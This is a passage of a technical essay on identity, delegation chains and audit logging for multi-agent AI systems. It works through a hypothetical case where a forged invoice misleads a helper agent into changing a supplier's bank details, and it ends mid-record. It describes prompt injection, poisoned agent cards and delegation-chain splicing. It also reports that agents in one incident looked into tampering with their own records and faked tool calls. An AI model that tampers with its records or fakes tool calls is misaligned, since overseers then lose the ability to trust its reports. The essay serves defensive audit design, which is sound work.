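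The policy engine decides whether to allow the action based on the identity that the connection proved. Oswal and Cadeddu warn against a common shortcut in which the framework writes the caller's name into a request header and the policy engine accepts it. The third sub-agent could then claim to be the coordinating agent and receive that agent's permissions. Their rule of using the identity proved by the connection is sound for a direct connection. If a gateway sits between the agent and the policy engine, the connection proves only the gateway's identity, so the agent also needs something like the WIMSE token.

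One agent may have different names in the database, the policy rules and the audit record because each uses its own format, and matching them could take an investigator days. Oswal and Cadeddu keep the formats separate but define a fixed mapping between them. They protect the audit format in particular because its entries are permanent, and a later change to the database shouldn't make old entries unreadable.

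The system calculates identifiers for the platform's internal agents from the customer and the class of agent instead of storing them. This avoids a database row that would carry no extra information. However, the identifier can't distinguish two agents of the same class working for the same customer.

The system also checks a kill switch before every action, so an operator can block an agent's next action without waiting for its short-lived credential to expire. The check adds time to every request, and the identity design needs a companion program beside each workload. Oswal and Cadeddu report that the identity part is running in private pilots, but give no measurements of how well it works.

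### Connecting an agent to the pipeline that built it

SPIRE can verify that a pod is the one the company meant to run, but it might not check the documents that the pod presents to others. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes this gap in Rossoctl, an open-source program that manages AI agents on Kubernetes. Each agent there presents an agent card, a file that describes the agent. An attacker who broke into the company's card storage could replace a card with one containing poisoned tool definitions, and SPIRE would still verify the pod.

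Red Hat's developers therefore sign the card when the company's build pipeline produces it. The pipeline is the automated process that turns source code into a running program. They use Sigstore, a signing system that does away with permanent signing keys:

1. The pipeline proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority with a token from GitHub, the code-hosting service where it runs.
2. The authority issues a certificate that lasts minutes.
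3. The pipeline signs the card, along with a statement of which source repository, code version and build process produced it.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log designed so that nobody can quietly change old entries.
5. The pipeline throws away the private key.

Rossoctl later checks the signature, the pipeline's identity and the log entry before marking the card as ready. SPIRE separately connects the card to the workload serving it. The pipeline's signature could be months old while the workload's credential is minutes old.

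The pipeline's key, like the helper's, disappears almost immediately, but an investigator can check its signature long afterwards because the log preserved the certificate and the time. Red Hat's comparison lists an audit trail for Sigstore but none for SPIRE. If Ana's company wanted equally durable evidence of the helper's credential, it would have to arrange that itself.

To let companies adopt the system gradually, Rossoctl accepts cards with no Sigstore signature even when enforcement is on, and blocks only cards whose signatures fail verification. An attacker who can replace a signed card might therefore remove its signature and pass it off as an old card. The card's status would show that it had no provenance, and the separate SPIRE check might catch the substitution, but the Sigstore check wouldn't block it.

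Red Hat plans to move the check earlier, using an experimental SPIRE feature that verifies a container image's signature before issuing an identity. A pod running an unsigned image would then get no credential. A further proposal would make SPIRE check the agent card too. Red Hat acknowledges that neither the pipeline's signature nor the runtime identity proves that an agent has the skills its card claims. The post is from the company's emerging-technologies blog, which covers work in development that isn't necessarily part of a supported product.

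### Four copies with one name

KubeDojo's example rule gives every pod with the same namespace and service account the same identifier. Ana's four sub-agents would all match a rule like that, so the problem of several copies sharing one name would remain. Registration is easy because the rule is written in advance for a kind of software, but for the same reason it can't contain the name of a copy that doesn't exist yet.

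Defenders reasonably answer that the standards don't require shared names. Salowey and colleagues distinguish a workload from its instances, and note that an instance may last only a fraction of a second. They allow an identifier to name either, and leave the choice to whoever runs the trust domain. AIMS requires agents to be uniquely identified but doesn't settle whether two copies count as two agents. There is a separate dispute about whether each instance should have its own name.

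A company can also keep the shared name and tell the copies apart in another way, for example by token number. Campbell and colleagues allow only one workload identifier per credential, because two would make access decisions and audits ambiguous, but they suggest using the token number to match records. If each of Ana's sub-agents had its own token, the payment system could log the token's number, and the identity server's records could show which copy received that token.

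This works only if the copies have separate tokens. The token number is optional, and Campbell and colleagues note that some issuing systems don't support it. Copies on the same machine would be indistinguishable even by their signatures if the node program gave every matching process the same cached certificate and key. A company that relies on this method should test it by starting two copies on one machine and comparing their public keys.

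*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes a way to give each agent its own identifier without registering each agent separately. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, observes that the person who creates an agent usually isn't authorized to set up credentials on the systems it will use. Companies therefore put all their agents on one shared credential and can no longer tell which agent took an action. Under the proposal, an administrator would configure the payment system once to trust the company's agent platform. The platform could then sign a statement for any new agent, with an identifier that it never reuses, and the payment system's authorization server would have to accept an identifier that it had never seen before.

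That would suit Ana's helper if the platform treated it as a separate agent, though Carleton is mainly thinking of agents that may last weeks or months. The draft is an early personal proposal with many blank sections. Its signed statement is still a bearer token, and proof of key possession is listed as a future addition. The proposal also shifts a lot of trust to the platform. If the platform gave two copies the same identifier, the payment system couldn't detect the mistake.

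### The same image with a different prompt

A more fundamental objection is that the container image hash SPIRE checks identifies the program that runs the agent, but much of the agent's behaviour comes from its instructions and whatever it reads. A helper that received a correct task message and one that received a forged invoice would have the same image, the same service account and equally valid credentials. The image may not include the model either, since many agents call one that runs on a provider's servers.

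An investigator can therefore learn much less from the image hash about an agent than about ordinary software, but checking it still rules out some explanations. If the company's approved image was running, nobody had replaced the helper's program, and the investigator can concentrate on the inputs and the model.

Kasselman and colleagues allow for wider checks under the term "posture assessment", which covers everything an issuer might examine before granting a credential, including the configuration, the origin of the software, statements by the operator and evidence from special hardware. Their first version, from March 2026, put this assessment in a separate layer called attestation. The July version makes it part of issuing credentials and requires no particular method, so an issuer that checks only the namespace and service account could still comply.

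A company could also put a hash of the task message into the helper's token, since Campbell and colleagues let companies add their own fields for internal use. The investigator could then check whether a saved message was the one the helper started with. But the kernel can't supply this hash, so it would have to come from the framework, and the identity server's signature wouldn't prove that the framework's claim was true. The hash would also cover only the start of the run. If the helper opened the forged invoice at 10:00:25, five seconds after receiving its token, the token would contain no record of it.

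Oswal and Cadeddu, who build on workload identity, largely concede the point. They consider it necessary but insufficient for a caller that chooses its own actions, so their system examines each action separately. That seems the right way to defend relying on workload identity. The payment system can use it to identify which software is calling, but it was never designed to detect whether that software has been misled.

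### What a valid credential leaves open

The last objection is that the investigator wants to know what someone did, and a credential shows only who could have acted. The helper's token would be just as valid if the helper had read one invoice and stopped. Salowey and colleagues say that a valid credential doesn't by itself authorize anything. They require a separate decision about each request and a trace of every authenticated request that others can inspect, whether or not the system allowed the request.

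The reply therefore depends on records made when the identity is used. A log entry by the payment system links the identity to an action, and a signed request is stronger evidence of that link because the payment system can't forge a signature under the helper's key. Neither proves that the change took effect. To prove that, the investigator needs the database's own history or a signed response, which WIMSE's request-signing method supports as an option.

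Authority is harder to recover, because a genuine identity doesn't show what Ana agreed to. In *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, Ni and Liu (2025) propose building her consent into the credential. Before issuing the credential, the identity server would send the request to the user, who would approve it with a digital signature. Ni and Liu leave open how users could do this in practice, which is harder when the agent is short-lived. For the helper to change the bank details at 10:00:31, Ana would have had to notice, understand and sign a request about an agent she had never heard of in less than 11 seconds.

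## Recording who delegated to whom in the credential itself

Ana can't approve every agent as it starts, but the company can record how her authority reached each one. The case for putting this record first is that accountability follows authority. Nobody can discipline or sue the helper, and it no longer exists, so the company can only trace its authority back through the third sub-agent and the coordinating agent to Ana. This sequence is the delegation chain.

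*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without a record that links the request to each delegation, the user can't tell which of the three agents is at fault.

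*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to record the first link. It extends OAuth and the login standard OpenID Connect. One token identifies the person, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token connects the two and limits what the agent may do. The paper also proposes translating a person's plain-language instructions into access rules that others can audit. For Ana, this scheme would cover the step to the coordinating agent, but her authority then passed through two more steps before it reached the helper.

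### Token exchange, step by step

In OAuth, an authorization server issues access tokens, which let a program use a particular system within set limits. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program trades one token for another. It is a published IETF standard, while most of the proposals that build on it are still drafts.

Suppose each of Ana's agents has its own workload credential and makes an exchange before passing work on. The coordinating agent trades Ana's token for one addressed to the third sub-agent, which trades that for one addressed to the helper. The last exchange happens just before 10:00:31:

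1. The helper sends the authorization server the token it received from the third sub-agent. This is the subject token, and it represents Ana, on whose behalf the helper is asking.
2. The helper also sends an actor token, such as its workload credential, to show who will be acting. It names the payment system as the target and lists the permissions it wants.
3. The server authenticates the caller, validates both tokens and applies the company's policy.
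4. If the request passes, the server issues a new token for the payment system. Ana remains the subject, the helper becomes the current actor, and the earlier actors move one level down.
5. The helper presents the new token to the payment system. The equivalent token in the specification's example lasts 60 seconds.

Without its time fields, the helper's token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.company.example",
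  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "suppliers:write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "helper-7",
    "act": {
      "sub": "invoice-agent-3",
      "act": {
        "sub": "coordinator"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" (subject) is Ana. Each "act" (actor) field names one agent, with the current actor outermost and the earliest one innermost. Read from the inside out, the "act" fields list the agents in the order they received authority.

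An exchange can also produce a token with no "act" field. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the payment system then can't tell the helper from Ana. The authorization server decides whether to include the actors. A request without an actor token can't produce delegation, so a company that wants a delegation chain has to make sure every agent sends an actor token.

A credential that names every nested actor still contains much less than a written grant of authority would. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports what Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, says every grant should record.

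| Item on Eichholtzer's list | Helper's token |
|---|---|
| Principal | Ana |
| Grantor | The previous actor, by implication |
| Actor | helper-7 |
| Permitted acts and their limits | Only those of the final token |
| Individual or joint action | Absent |
| Validity and status | Only the final token's expiry |
| Whether the actor may delegate further | Absent, unless the server adds a field naming who may act next |

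Liu, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (2026) that "act" records only each actor's identity. Jones and colleagues deliberately exclude expiry times and intended recipients from it. On day 21 the investigator could therefore see that authority passed from the third sub-agent to the helper, but not when. The token also wouldn't show whether the permission to edit supplier records came from Ana or first appeared at a later exchange.

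### Why earlier actors are informational only

When the payment system decides whether to allow a call, RFC 8693 lets it consider only the credential's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions". The payment system could therefore refuse the call because invoice helpers may not edit bank details, but not because one of the earlier actors is a sub-agent that the company no longer trusts.

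Relying on the older entries is risky because the server copies them from the token it receives and may have no way to check them. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an unreviewed write-up from February 2026, argues that labeling the entries "informational" doesn't make this harmless, because auditors will use the chain once a company logs it. That is right in Ana's case. The rule doesn't stop the investigator from reading every nested entry, but the investigator most needs the older ones, which the standard protects least.

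The names in the nest are also only identifiers. In *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens*, McGuinness proposes adding keys to them. The payment system would check the helper's key, and the earlier actors' keys could stay in the nest as history.

A smaller gap is that RFC 8693 doesn't specify whether to keep a duplicate name when an actor exchanges its own token again. Binula, a developer implementing the standard, asked the OAuth mailing list about a case where an actor had done this to change the target, and the server had nested the same name twice. If Ana's sub-agents and helper all used the name invoice-agent, the same pattern could mean either that a sub-agent had delegated to a helper or that a single agent had made two exchanges.

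### Keeping Ana's request attached to the job

A chain of names doesn't show what Ana asked for. Transaction tokens, defined in another draft from the OAuth group, add that information within one trust domain. When a request enters the company's systems, a dedicated server issues a short-lived token containing the user's identity, a unique transaction identifier and details of the request. Each service passes the token on with those details unchanged.

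In Ana's job, the transaction token could contain the 40 invoice numbers from 10:00:00. The helper would present it with its own credential at 10:00:31, and the payment system could compare the requested change with the original task. But the token records where a job started better than the path it took, so it might not show that the third sub-agent started the helper. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across access tokens, transaction tokens and the grants that cross company boundaries. The draft proposes a consistent representation based on "act".

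If an outside firm hosts the supplier database, the database probably won't accept a token from the company's own server. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Parecki, Schwenkschuster and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second stage. The helper first exchanges its token for a signed grant addressed to the host's authorization server. It then presents the grant to that server, which issues a local token for the database. By May 2026 the draft had reached version 12 and the IETF's last call for comments, during which one reviewer rated it "Not Ready".

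The host still has to trust the company for everything that happened before the grant. Chiradeep (2026) points out on the OAuth mailing list that a downstream server can read which recipient an incoming token was intended for but can't verify that the upstream server enforced that restriction.

### Preventing false chains

That trust can fail even when every server is honest. An agent may work on several jobs. If the authorization server validates the subject token and the actor token separately, a dishonest agent could combine tokens from unrelated jobs, and the server would sign a delegation chain that never happened. On day 21 the investigator might find a genuine signature on a false record that another department's agent had acted for Ana.

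Chiradeep recommends that the server make two checks at every exchange. The first is that the subject token was meant for the actor presenting it, so that no other agent can use a token addressed to helper-7. The second is that the actor is allowed to act for Ana, either through a company policy or through "may_act", an optional field in RFC 8693 that names an authorized actor. Both checks are needed because the first fails if an agent can request a token addressed to anyone it chooses, and the second doesn't show that the two tokens belong to the same job.

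Both checks are harder with short-lived agents. A token may be addressed to a service called invoice-agent while the copy presenting it is called invoice-agent-3, so the server needs a reliable way to match the two names. The recipient field is optional in this token format, and the server can't run this check on a token that omits it.

Lombardo, a security architect at AWS, objected in the same discussion that no single rule could suit every authorization server, because it's often impossible to predict who will need a token. He preferred to let the server decide each exchange based on its own risk assessment. Dissanayaka, who is working on a related draft, shared the concern about fixed lists and suggested an intermediate step in which the server approves each new delegation as it arises.

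Chiradeep replied that operators can't assess a risk nobody has told them about, and knew of no mainstream authorization server that validates the integrity of delegation chains. By the end, Chiradeep was mainly asking for the standards to name the attacks and recommend checking the recipient when the token specifies one. These requests seem hard to oppose, because they leave the difficult decisions to the operator and add only a comparison of names.

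### What each agent signs in the actor-chain draft

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefónica and Aryaka (2026), is a more ambitious proposal that lets each agent sign its own step. Companies can choose between "declared" chains, which only the authorization server vouches for, and "verified" chains, which add the agents' signatures. They can also show each recipient the full chain, part of it or only the current actor. In a bank's payment pipeline, for example, the fraud-scoring service needs only the identity of its caller, sanctions screening.

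At the start of a verified job, the authorization server creates a random workflow identifier that stays the same in every later token. It also supplies a random starting value, c₀. Before each exchange, the agent signs a step proof with these main fields:

| Field | Helper's proof |
|---|---|
| Workflow identifier | The one for Ana's job |
| Previous state | The value left by the third sub-agent's step |
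| Subject | Ana |
| Chain so far | coordinator, invoice-agent-3, helper-7 |
| Next recipient | The payment system |
| Time of signing | Just before 10:00:31 |

The server checks the proof and works out a new state. If pᵢ is the proof for step i and H is a hash function, the calculation is roughly

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, H(pᵢ), details of the job).

The server signs this state and puts it in the new token, and the next agent has to include the state in its own proof. Changing the third sub-agent's proof afterwards would change that proof's hash and every state that follows.

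This also makes it harder to combine tokens from unrelated jobs. A proof from another department's job would contain a different workflow identifier and previous state, so the server would reject it. The server must also confirm that the agent was an intended recipient of the incoming token, and it can't issue a token with a broader target than the one the agent signed for. Prasad and colleagues say that the recipient check reduces but doesn't eliminate this kind of misuse.

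The signed times would help the investigator, because the server rejects a proof whose time differs too much from its own clock. The suggested tolerance is about 60 seconds, which is precise enough to place the helper's step in Ana's job rather than in the second week, but not to prove that a payment at 10:00:28 came before a change at 10:00:31.

Recipients may also use the chain they can see to decide whether to allow a call, which plain RFC 8693 forbids. For instance, the payment system could require a human approver's name in the chain before accepting any change to bank details.

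The proposal has several limits that matter for Ana's company:

- Ana signs nothing. The first signature belongs to the coordinating agent, and the authorization server vouches for her part.
- The coordinating agent starts four sub-agents, so the job has several branches. They share a workflow identifier, but no single token lists them all, and the investigator has to rebuild the tree from the server's records.
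- An agent and its own authorization server can still collude to produce an invalid token.
- The final token contains hashes of the proofs instead of the proofs themselves, so someone has to keep the originals.

The last limit could easily ruin the investigation. Prasad and colleagues recommend tokens that last one to ten minutes, and recommend that servers keep the proofs for at least the longest token's lifetime plus an audit period the company chooses. A company that chose 14 days could follow this advice and have no proofs left on day 21. The company would also need to keep the agents' public keys.

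*OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), a related IETF draft, uses a signed receipt at each step to record which issuer added an actor. A companion IETF draft from July 2026 instead has each actor sign its own step and links the proofs by their hashes. A company that adopts any of these drafts now may have to replace it when the OAuth group settles on one.

### Narrowing a token without calling a server

All of these designs need an authorization server at each step. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues at Google introduced in 2014, are tokens that any holder can restrict without contacting anyone. They use HMAC, a hash function that takes a secret key as well as a text.

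Suppose the payment system has a secret key K and issues a token for settling Ana's 40 invoices. It takes "settle" to include reading and editing the relevant supplier records. Each holder can then add a restriction, using the previous result as the key:

| Who adds the text | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment system | Settle the 40 invoices in Ana's batch | t₀ = HMAC(K, text) |
| Coordinating agent | Only invoices 21 to 30 | t₁ = HMAC(t₀, text) |
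| Third sub-agent | Only read | t₂ = HMAC(t₁, text) |
| Third sub-agent | Only supplier 17's record | t₃ = HMAC(t₂, text) |
| Third sub-agent | Only until 10:00:50 | t₄ = HMAC(t₃, text) |

The helper receives the five texts and t₄, but none of the earlier results. To remove "only read", it would need a valid result for the shorter list. Computing that requires t₁, which the helper can't derive from t₄. The payment system has K, so it can recompute all five results and compare the last one with t₄. It then checks the request against each restriction. It would refuse the 10:00:31 request to change the bank details because the helper may only read.

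The supplier would then have been paid, provided the third sub-agent had narrowed the token. If a forged invoice had misled that sub-agent, its model might have left the token broad enough for the helper to make the change. It would be safer for the framework to apply the restrictions based on the type of helper, without relying on the model.

Macaroons are less useful as evidence. A macaroon records how the agents' authority narrowed, which an "act" nest doesn't, but it leaves out the agents' names, since the "Who adds the text" column above isn't part of the token. An "act" nest does keep the names. Checking a macaroon also requires K, and anyone who knows K can forge one, so an outside auditor would have to trust the payment system.

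Biscuit, a later token format, removes the shared secret. The issuer signs the first block of permissions and includes a public key for the next block. The holder signs its restrictions with the matching private key, adds another public key and passes the token on. An auditor needs only the issuer's public key to check the whole sequence. The keys for later blocks are temporary and don't identify the agents that used them. But Biscuit also lets an outside party sign a block with a key that others already know.

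With either format, delegation may leave no trace until someone uses the token. If the helper had received its narrowed token and ended without making a call, no authorization server would have a record of the delegation. Token exchange adds more overhead at each step, but the server can log every grant of authority, including unused ones.

### The cost of an exchange at every step

Chiradeep objects that checking every delegation centrally adds a round trip to the authorization server at each step, and that all the agents stop working together if that server fails. Chiradeep doesn't measure either effect, but Ana's job gives some idea of their size.

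The coordinating agent needs four tokens, one for each sub-agent. The third sub-agent needs another for the helper, and the helper and all four sub-agents need one each for the payment system. That makes ten exchanges in a minute, but only three are on the path from Ana to the helper's edit. Assuming each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, those three would add 0.15 seconds. The helper alone ran for 13 seconds, so the delay would hardly matter.

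An outage would matter more. If the authorization server were unavailable from 10:00:00 to 10:01:00, nobody could start a sub-agent with a proper token, and the whole job would fail. The company might let agents continue under a shared account during outages, but the record would then be weakest when its systems were already failing. Chiradeep suggests delegation receipts signed in advance for places with unreliable connections.

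Withdrawing authority also takes time to take effect. Jones and colleagues say that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If Ana had cancelled the job at 10:00:25, the server could have refused the helper's next exchange, but any token the helper already held would normally have kept working until it expired.

### Steps that never enter the chain

The most common gap may be inside the framework. Under the actor-chain draft, an agent joins the chain only when it exchanges a token in order to act, not when it receives one. If the helper were another conversation in the same process, the framework could send the helper's request with the third sub-agent's token. The chain would be valid but would end at invoice-agent-3, with no sign of the helper. The chain can include a sub-agent only if the framework treats it as a separate actor, and the authorization server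 can't detect when the framework hasn't done so.

Older systems cause a similar gap. Sweeney (2026), who is building a product for delegating credentials, describes shopping agents that work across many retail sites. Some of those sites have no authorization server and accept only a session cookie, a value a browser sends to show that someone has logged in. The chain stops there because a cookie has no place for the list of actors. API keys have the same problem. If the supplier database accepted only a fixed API key, Ana's company could have a complete chain up to its own gateway, but the database log would show only the key's name.

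Sweeney asked a proposed IETF group on agent auditing to provide a form of evidence that doesn't depend on OAuth, and to explain how chains should continue across such steps. Kuehlewind (2026), who proposed the group with Birkholz, answered that the auditing architecture should also work with other kinds of authorization, but that composing delegation chains was outside the group's scope. For now, companies have to record the connection themselves, for example by having their gateway log the incoming token beside each call it makes with the API key.

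### Authority to act and the act itself

Even without these gaps, a complete, signed chain from the coordinating agent to the helper would show that the helper had authority to write to supplier records, and that the authorization server had issued this authority in Ana's name. It wouldn't show whether her request covered a new bank account, because "suppliers:write" is a broad translation of her words. In assessing government infrastructure, Eichholtzer rates authentication of the person who approves an action as strong, but describes confirming that a specific action falls within an agent's authority as still "to be built".

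The chain also doesn't contain the new account number. Prasad and colleagues warn that a valid chain doesn't make a request's content safe or correct, and they leave recipients to check it themselves. Their draft includes an optional acknowledgment in which a recipient signs that it accepted responsibility for a particular step. The payment system could sign this acknowledgment for the helper's token at 10:00:31 and then fail to save the change, or save a different number. Prasad and colleagues leave signed statements of the final result to future work.

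## Linking ordinary logs with shared identifiers

To find out which account number the payment system saved, the investigator has to check that system's log and the other logs covering the same minute. Some people argue that most investigations fail because nobody can join these records, and that forgery is much rarer. They therefore think companies should begin by putting consistent identifiers in the logs they already keep.

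Kühlewind (2026) comes close to this position in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for a session at the IETF. Kühlewind argues that system logs, tracing systems and authorization frameworks each capture part of what happened, but lack a common way to connect a user's intent, the delegation chain, the permissions and the resulting action when several organisations are involved.

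### How often joining is the problem

Nobody seems to have counted how often investigations of agents fail for each reason, so "most" is a guess. The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face gives it some support, because Hugging Face had traces of the attack and OpenAI had records of the runs behind it, yet each company began investigating from its own records. The surveys are weaker evidence, because the 46% of organisations that couldn't easily produce one agent's audit trail may have had logs that couldn't be linked or logs that were incomplete.

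NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants discussed traceability across agent workflows, which is consistent with linking logs through shared identifiers. But they also warned that ordinary network and identity monitoring may not capture a prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions) or a change in a model's behaviour, in which case there would be no record to link. Records can also be forged. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that in the Hugging Face incident some agents looked into tampering with their own records, and some transcripts contained faked tool calls.

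The eight failures that the investigator met on day 21 provide another test of the claim. Shared identifiers would help with the shared service account, the reused names and the records split between organisations. They would also expose the helper's unrecorded start, if the framework wrote a record of it. They wouldn't recover logs lost with the machine or text that nobody kept, and they wouldn't date a signature made with an expired credential. Two copies restored from one snapshot would probably share an identifier, so it wouldn't distinguish them. Helping with four of the eight failures is worthwhile for a few extra fields, but it falls short of "most", and nobody knows how often each failure occurs.

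### How a trace identifier travels

Engineers already join logs this way in ordinary software, where one click on a website may set off calls to dozens of services. A trace identifier is a value that every program copies into its records of one job. The common format is Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). When the helper calls the payment system, the framework adds a line like this to the request:

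```
traceparent: 00-7c1e5a90b2d84f36a1c0e97f3b5d2846-5f2a9c01d7e3b864-01
```

The first two characters give the version of the format. The next 32 are the trace identifier, which a program chose at random when Ana made her request. The 16 after that are the parent identifier, which identifies the step making this call. The payment system writes both values in its log and gives its own step a new identifier. If it called anything else, it would pass on that new identifier as the parent. On day 21 the investigator can search every log for the trace identifier, then follow the parent identifiers from the edit back to Ana.

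Parent identifiers also show part of the order of events without relying on clocks. The helper's edit must have come after the helper's start, whatever the two machines' clocks showed. But if the third sub-agent sent a payment while its helper edited the bank details, those steps are on separate branches, and their parent identifiers don't show which came first. The investigator needs the payment system's own sequence of entries to determine that.

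Linking logs this way works only if every program passes the identifier along. If the framework starts the helper in a new process without passing on the trace identifier, the tracing software will normally generate a new one. A search for Ana's job then won't find the helper's records, even though every record is accurate. Trace Context also allows a gateway to start a new trace for requests from outside, to protect against abuse. An outside firm that hosts the supplier database might therefore log a different identifier from the company's, and the two logs could be linked only if someone had recorded both identifiers together.

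Sampling can discard the entire trace of a job. Companies often keep only a fraction of their traces, because engineers looking for a slow service don't need all of them. The final two characters of the line include a flag showing whether the caller may have recorded the trace. If Ana's company kept a random 1% of its traces, there would be a 99% chance that it had discarded the one for her job. A company that wants to use traces as evidence has to keep the trace of every job that moves money or changes a supplier.

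### When accurate records still don't match

Case (2026), in *Operational Identity*, offers a formal way to find the forgotten identifier. The paper isn't about AI agents. It concerns any system that must decide whether two records refer to the same thing. Such a system has a declared rule and also a rule that its software applies in practice. The two can differ even when every record is correct and no record contradicts another. Case looks for a pair of records r and s for which

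r ∼ s, but I(r) ≠ I(s).

Here r ∼ s means that the declared rule treats records r and s as belonging together, and I is the software's treatment of each record, such as the identifier it assigns. Suppose Ana's company declares that everything done for one request is one job. If a record of the third sub-agent and a record of its helper have different trace identifiers, that pair alone shows that the software doesn't follow the rule. The company could look for such a pair before anything goes wrong by running a test job that starts a helper and comparing the identifiers in every log.

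The test doesn't catch software that gives the same identifier to two things the rule separates, such as two restored copies of a sub-agent. A pass can also become a failure as the investigator learns more of the history. If the investigator learns on day 21 that the third sub-agent started the helper, records that seemed to come from two jobs turn out to belong to one, and their identifiers differ.

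### What OpenTelemetry adds

Trace Context covers how identifiers travel between programs but not what each program should record. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project, supplies a format for those records. Its basic record is a span, which describes one operation and contains the trace identifier, the span's own identifier, its parent's identifier, and start and end times. The project's conventions for generative AI standardize the names of operations, such as invoking an agent, calling a model and executing a tool, and the names of the fields for the agent, the conversation and the tool call. The investigator could therefore run the same search whichever framework the company had used.

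Two of OpenTelemetry's defaults could leave gaps in the record of Ana's case. Under the conventions, programs should not capture prompts and outputs unless someone turns this on, since the text may be sensitive. The trace would then show that the helper called a model, but not what text the model received. OpenTelemetry's libraries also normally send a span only after the operation has finished, often in batches a few seconds apart. If the host had shut the machine down at 10:00:32, the helper's span would still have been in memory and would have been lost. A separate record sent as soon as the helper started would have survived the shutdown.

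### Where the account number came from

A parent identifier shows which step started another, but information can also pass between steps that did not start one another. Suppose the second sub-agent read the forged invoice and saved the new account number in a shared file, where the helper found it. An investigator tracing parent identifiers back from the helper would reach the third sub-agent and then Ana, and would have no reason to look at the second sub-agent.

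W3C has a separate model for this, called PROV. It describes a history in terms of entities such as files, activities such as tool calls, and agents, which can be people, organisations or software. PROV-AGENT, which researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and elsewhere published in 2025, extends PROV to the prompts, model calls and tool calls of AI agents. PROV's relations would describe Ana's job like this:

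| Relation | In Ana's job |
|---|---|
| Acted on behalf of | helper-7 for invoice-agent-3, invoice-agent-3 for the coordinating agent, the coordinating agent for Ana |
| Was associated with | The edit, with helper-7 |
| Was informed by | The edit, by the helper's model call |
| Used | The model call used the shared file |
| Was generated by | The shared file, by the second sub-agent's tool call |

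"Acted on behalf of" connects two agents and shows the line of responsibility. "Was informed by" connects two activities, one of which used something the other had produced. The investigator follows the last three rows from the edit to the second sub-agent, and from there to the forged invoice.

Even this would show only that the invoice was among the model's inputs, which also included its instructions and the third sub-agent's task message. PROV cannot show which input led the model to make the edit. Recording the extra detail also makes more work for the company, because every tool has to report what it read as well as what it did.

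### The audit architecture

Neither Trace Context nor a plain span has a standard place to record Ana's authority. In a draft of September 2026, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest extending Trace Context with identity, delegation and the state of authorization. Each party records its own behaviour, so no central observer has to see everything. The user's software records requests and approvals, the agents record their actions and delegations, and outside services record what they carried out. A separate auditing service puts the records in a standard form, signs them and registers them in a transparency log. Kühlewind and Birkholz want that service to be independent of the agents, because an agent's record of itself may be useful for monitoring but can't settle a dispute with an outsider.

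Each request also carries an audit context containing the trace identifier, the parent identifier, the current actor, the person the actor is working for, the delegation chain and a reference to the permissions in force. This context can travel in the request's headers or inside an access token. Its delegation chain is a flat list of names for joining records, while the nested "act" field remains the version signed by the authorization server. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave the method for reconciling the two to future work.

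The draft proposes four types of record:

- **Interaction records** cover prompts, responses, approvals and refusals. They can also cover messages between agents.
- **Action records** cover calls to tools and services, at the point where the call takes effect.
- **Delegation records** name who gave authority to whom, with its scope and any constraints.
- **Authorization transition records** cover each change in permissions, from the first grant through approvals and narrowing to revocation or expiry.

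By replaying the transition records in order, an investigator can see whether the permission to edit supplier records was there from 10:00:00 or first appeared at a later exchange. The helper's token did not contain this information.

The draft is less clear about who writes an action record. In one passage, the agent does. In others, the record is written at the boundary where the call took effect, which in Ana's case is the payment system. Keeping a record from each would be wise. The framework can record the account number that the helper asked for, and the payment system can record the number it saved, ideally by reading it back from the database. If the numbers differ, the error occurred somewhere between those two points.

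Kühlewind and Birkholz also describe an arrangement without a separate store, in which each agent keeps its own records and sends copies to the agents it deals with. If a helper existed for only 13 seconds, those copies would be the only records left.

### The records of Ana's job

None of the four types covers an agent's start or end, but Kühlewind and Birkholz list sub-agent invocations and terminations among the signals an agent should emit. A company could therefore add two types of its own. The main records would then be as follows, all with the same trace identifier.

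| Time | Record | Written by | Parent | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | int-1, interaction | Ana's software | None | Ana asks for 40 invoices to be settled |
| 10:00:00 | auth-1, authorization transition | Authorization server | int-1 | The coordinating agent may make payments and edit supplier records |
| 10:00:05 | del-1 to del-4, delegation | Framework | int-1 | The coordinating agent passes ten invoices to each sub-agent |
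| 10:00:20 | del-5, delegation | Framework | del-3 | invoice-agent-3 lets helper-7 edit supplier records |
| 10:00:20 | start-7, start | Framework | del-5 | helper-7 starts, with its program version and a hash of its instructions |
| 10:00:20 | int-2, interaction | Framework | start-7 | invoice-agent-3's task message to helper-7 |
| 10:00:31 | act-1, action | Payment system | int-2 | helper-7 changes supplier 17's bank details |
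| 10:00:33 | end-7, end | Framework | start-7 | helper-7 finishes normally after one change |

The other agents would have start and end records too, and a strict reading of the draft would add a transition record whenever a token narrowed someone's permissions or expired. Adapted from the draft's sample, the payment system's entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-1",
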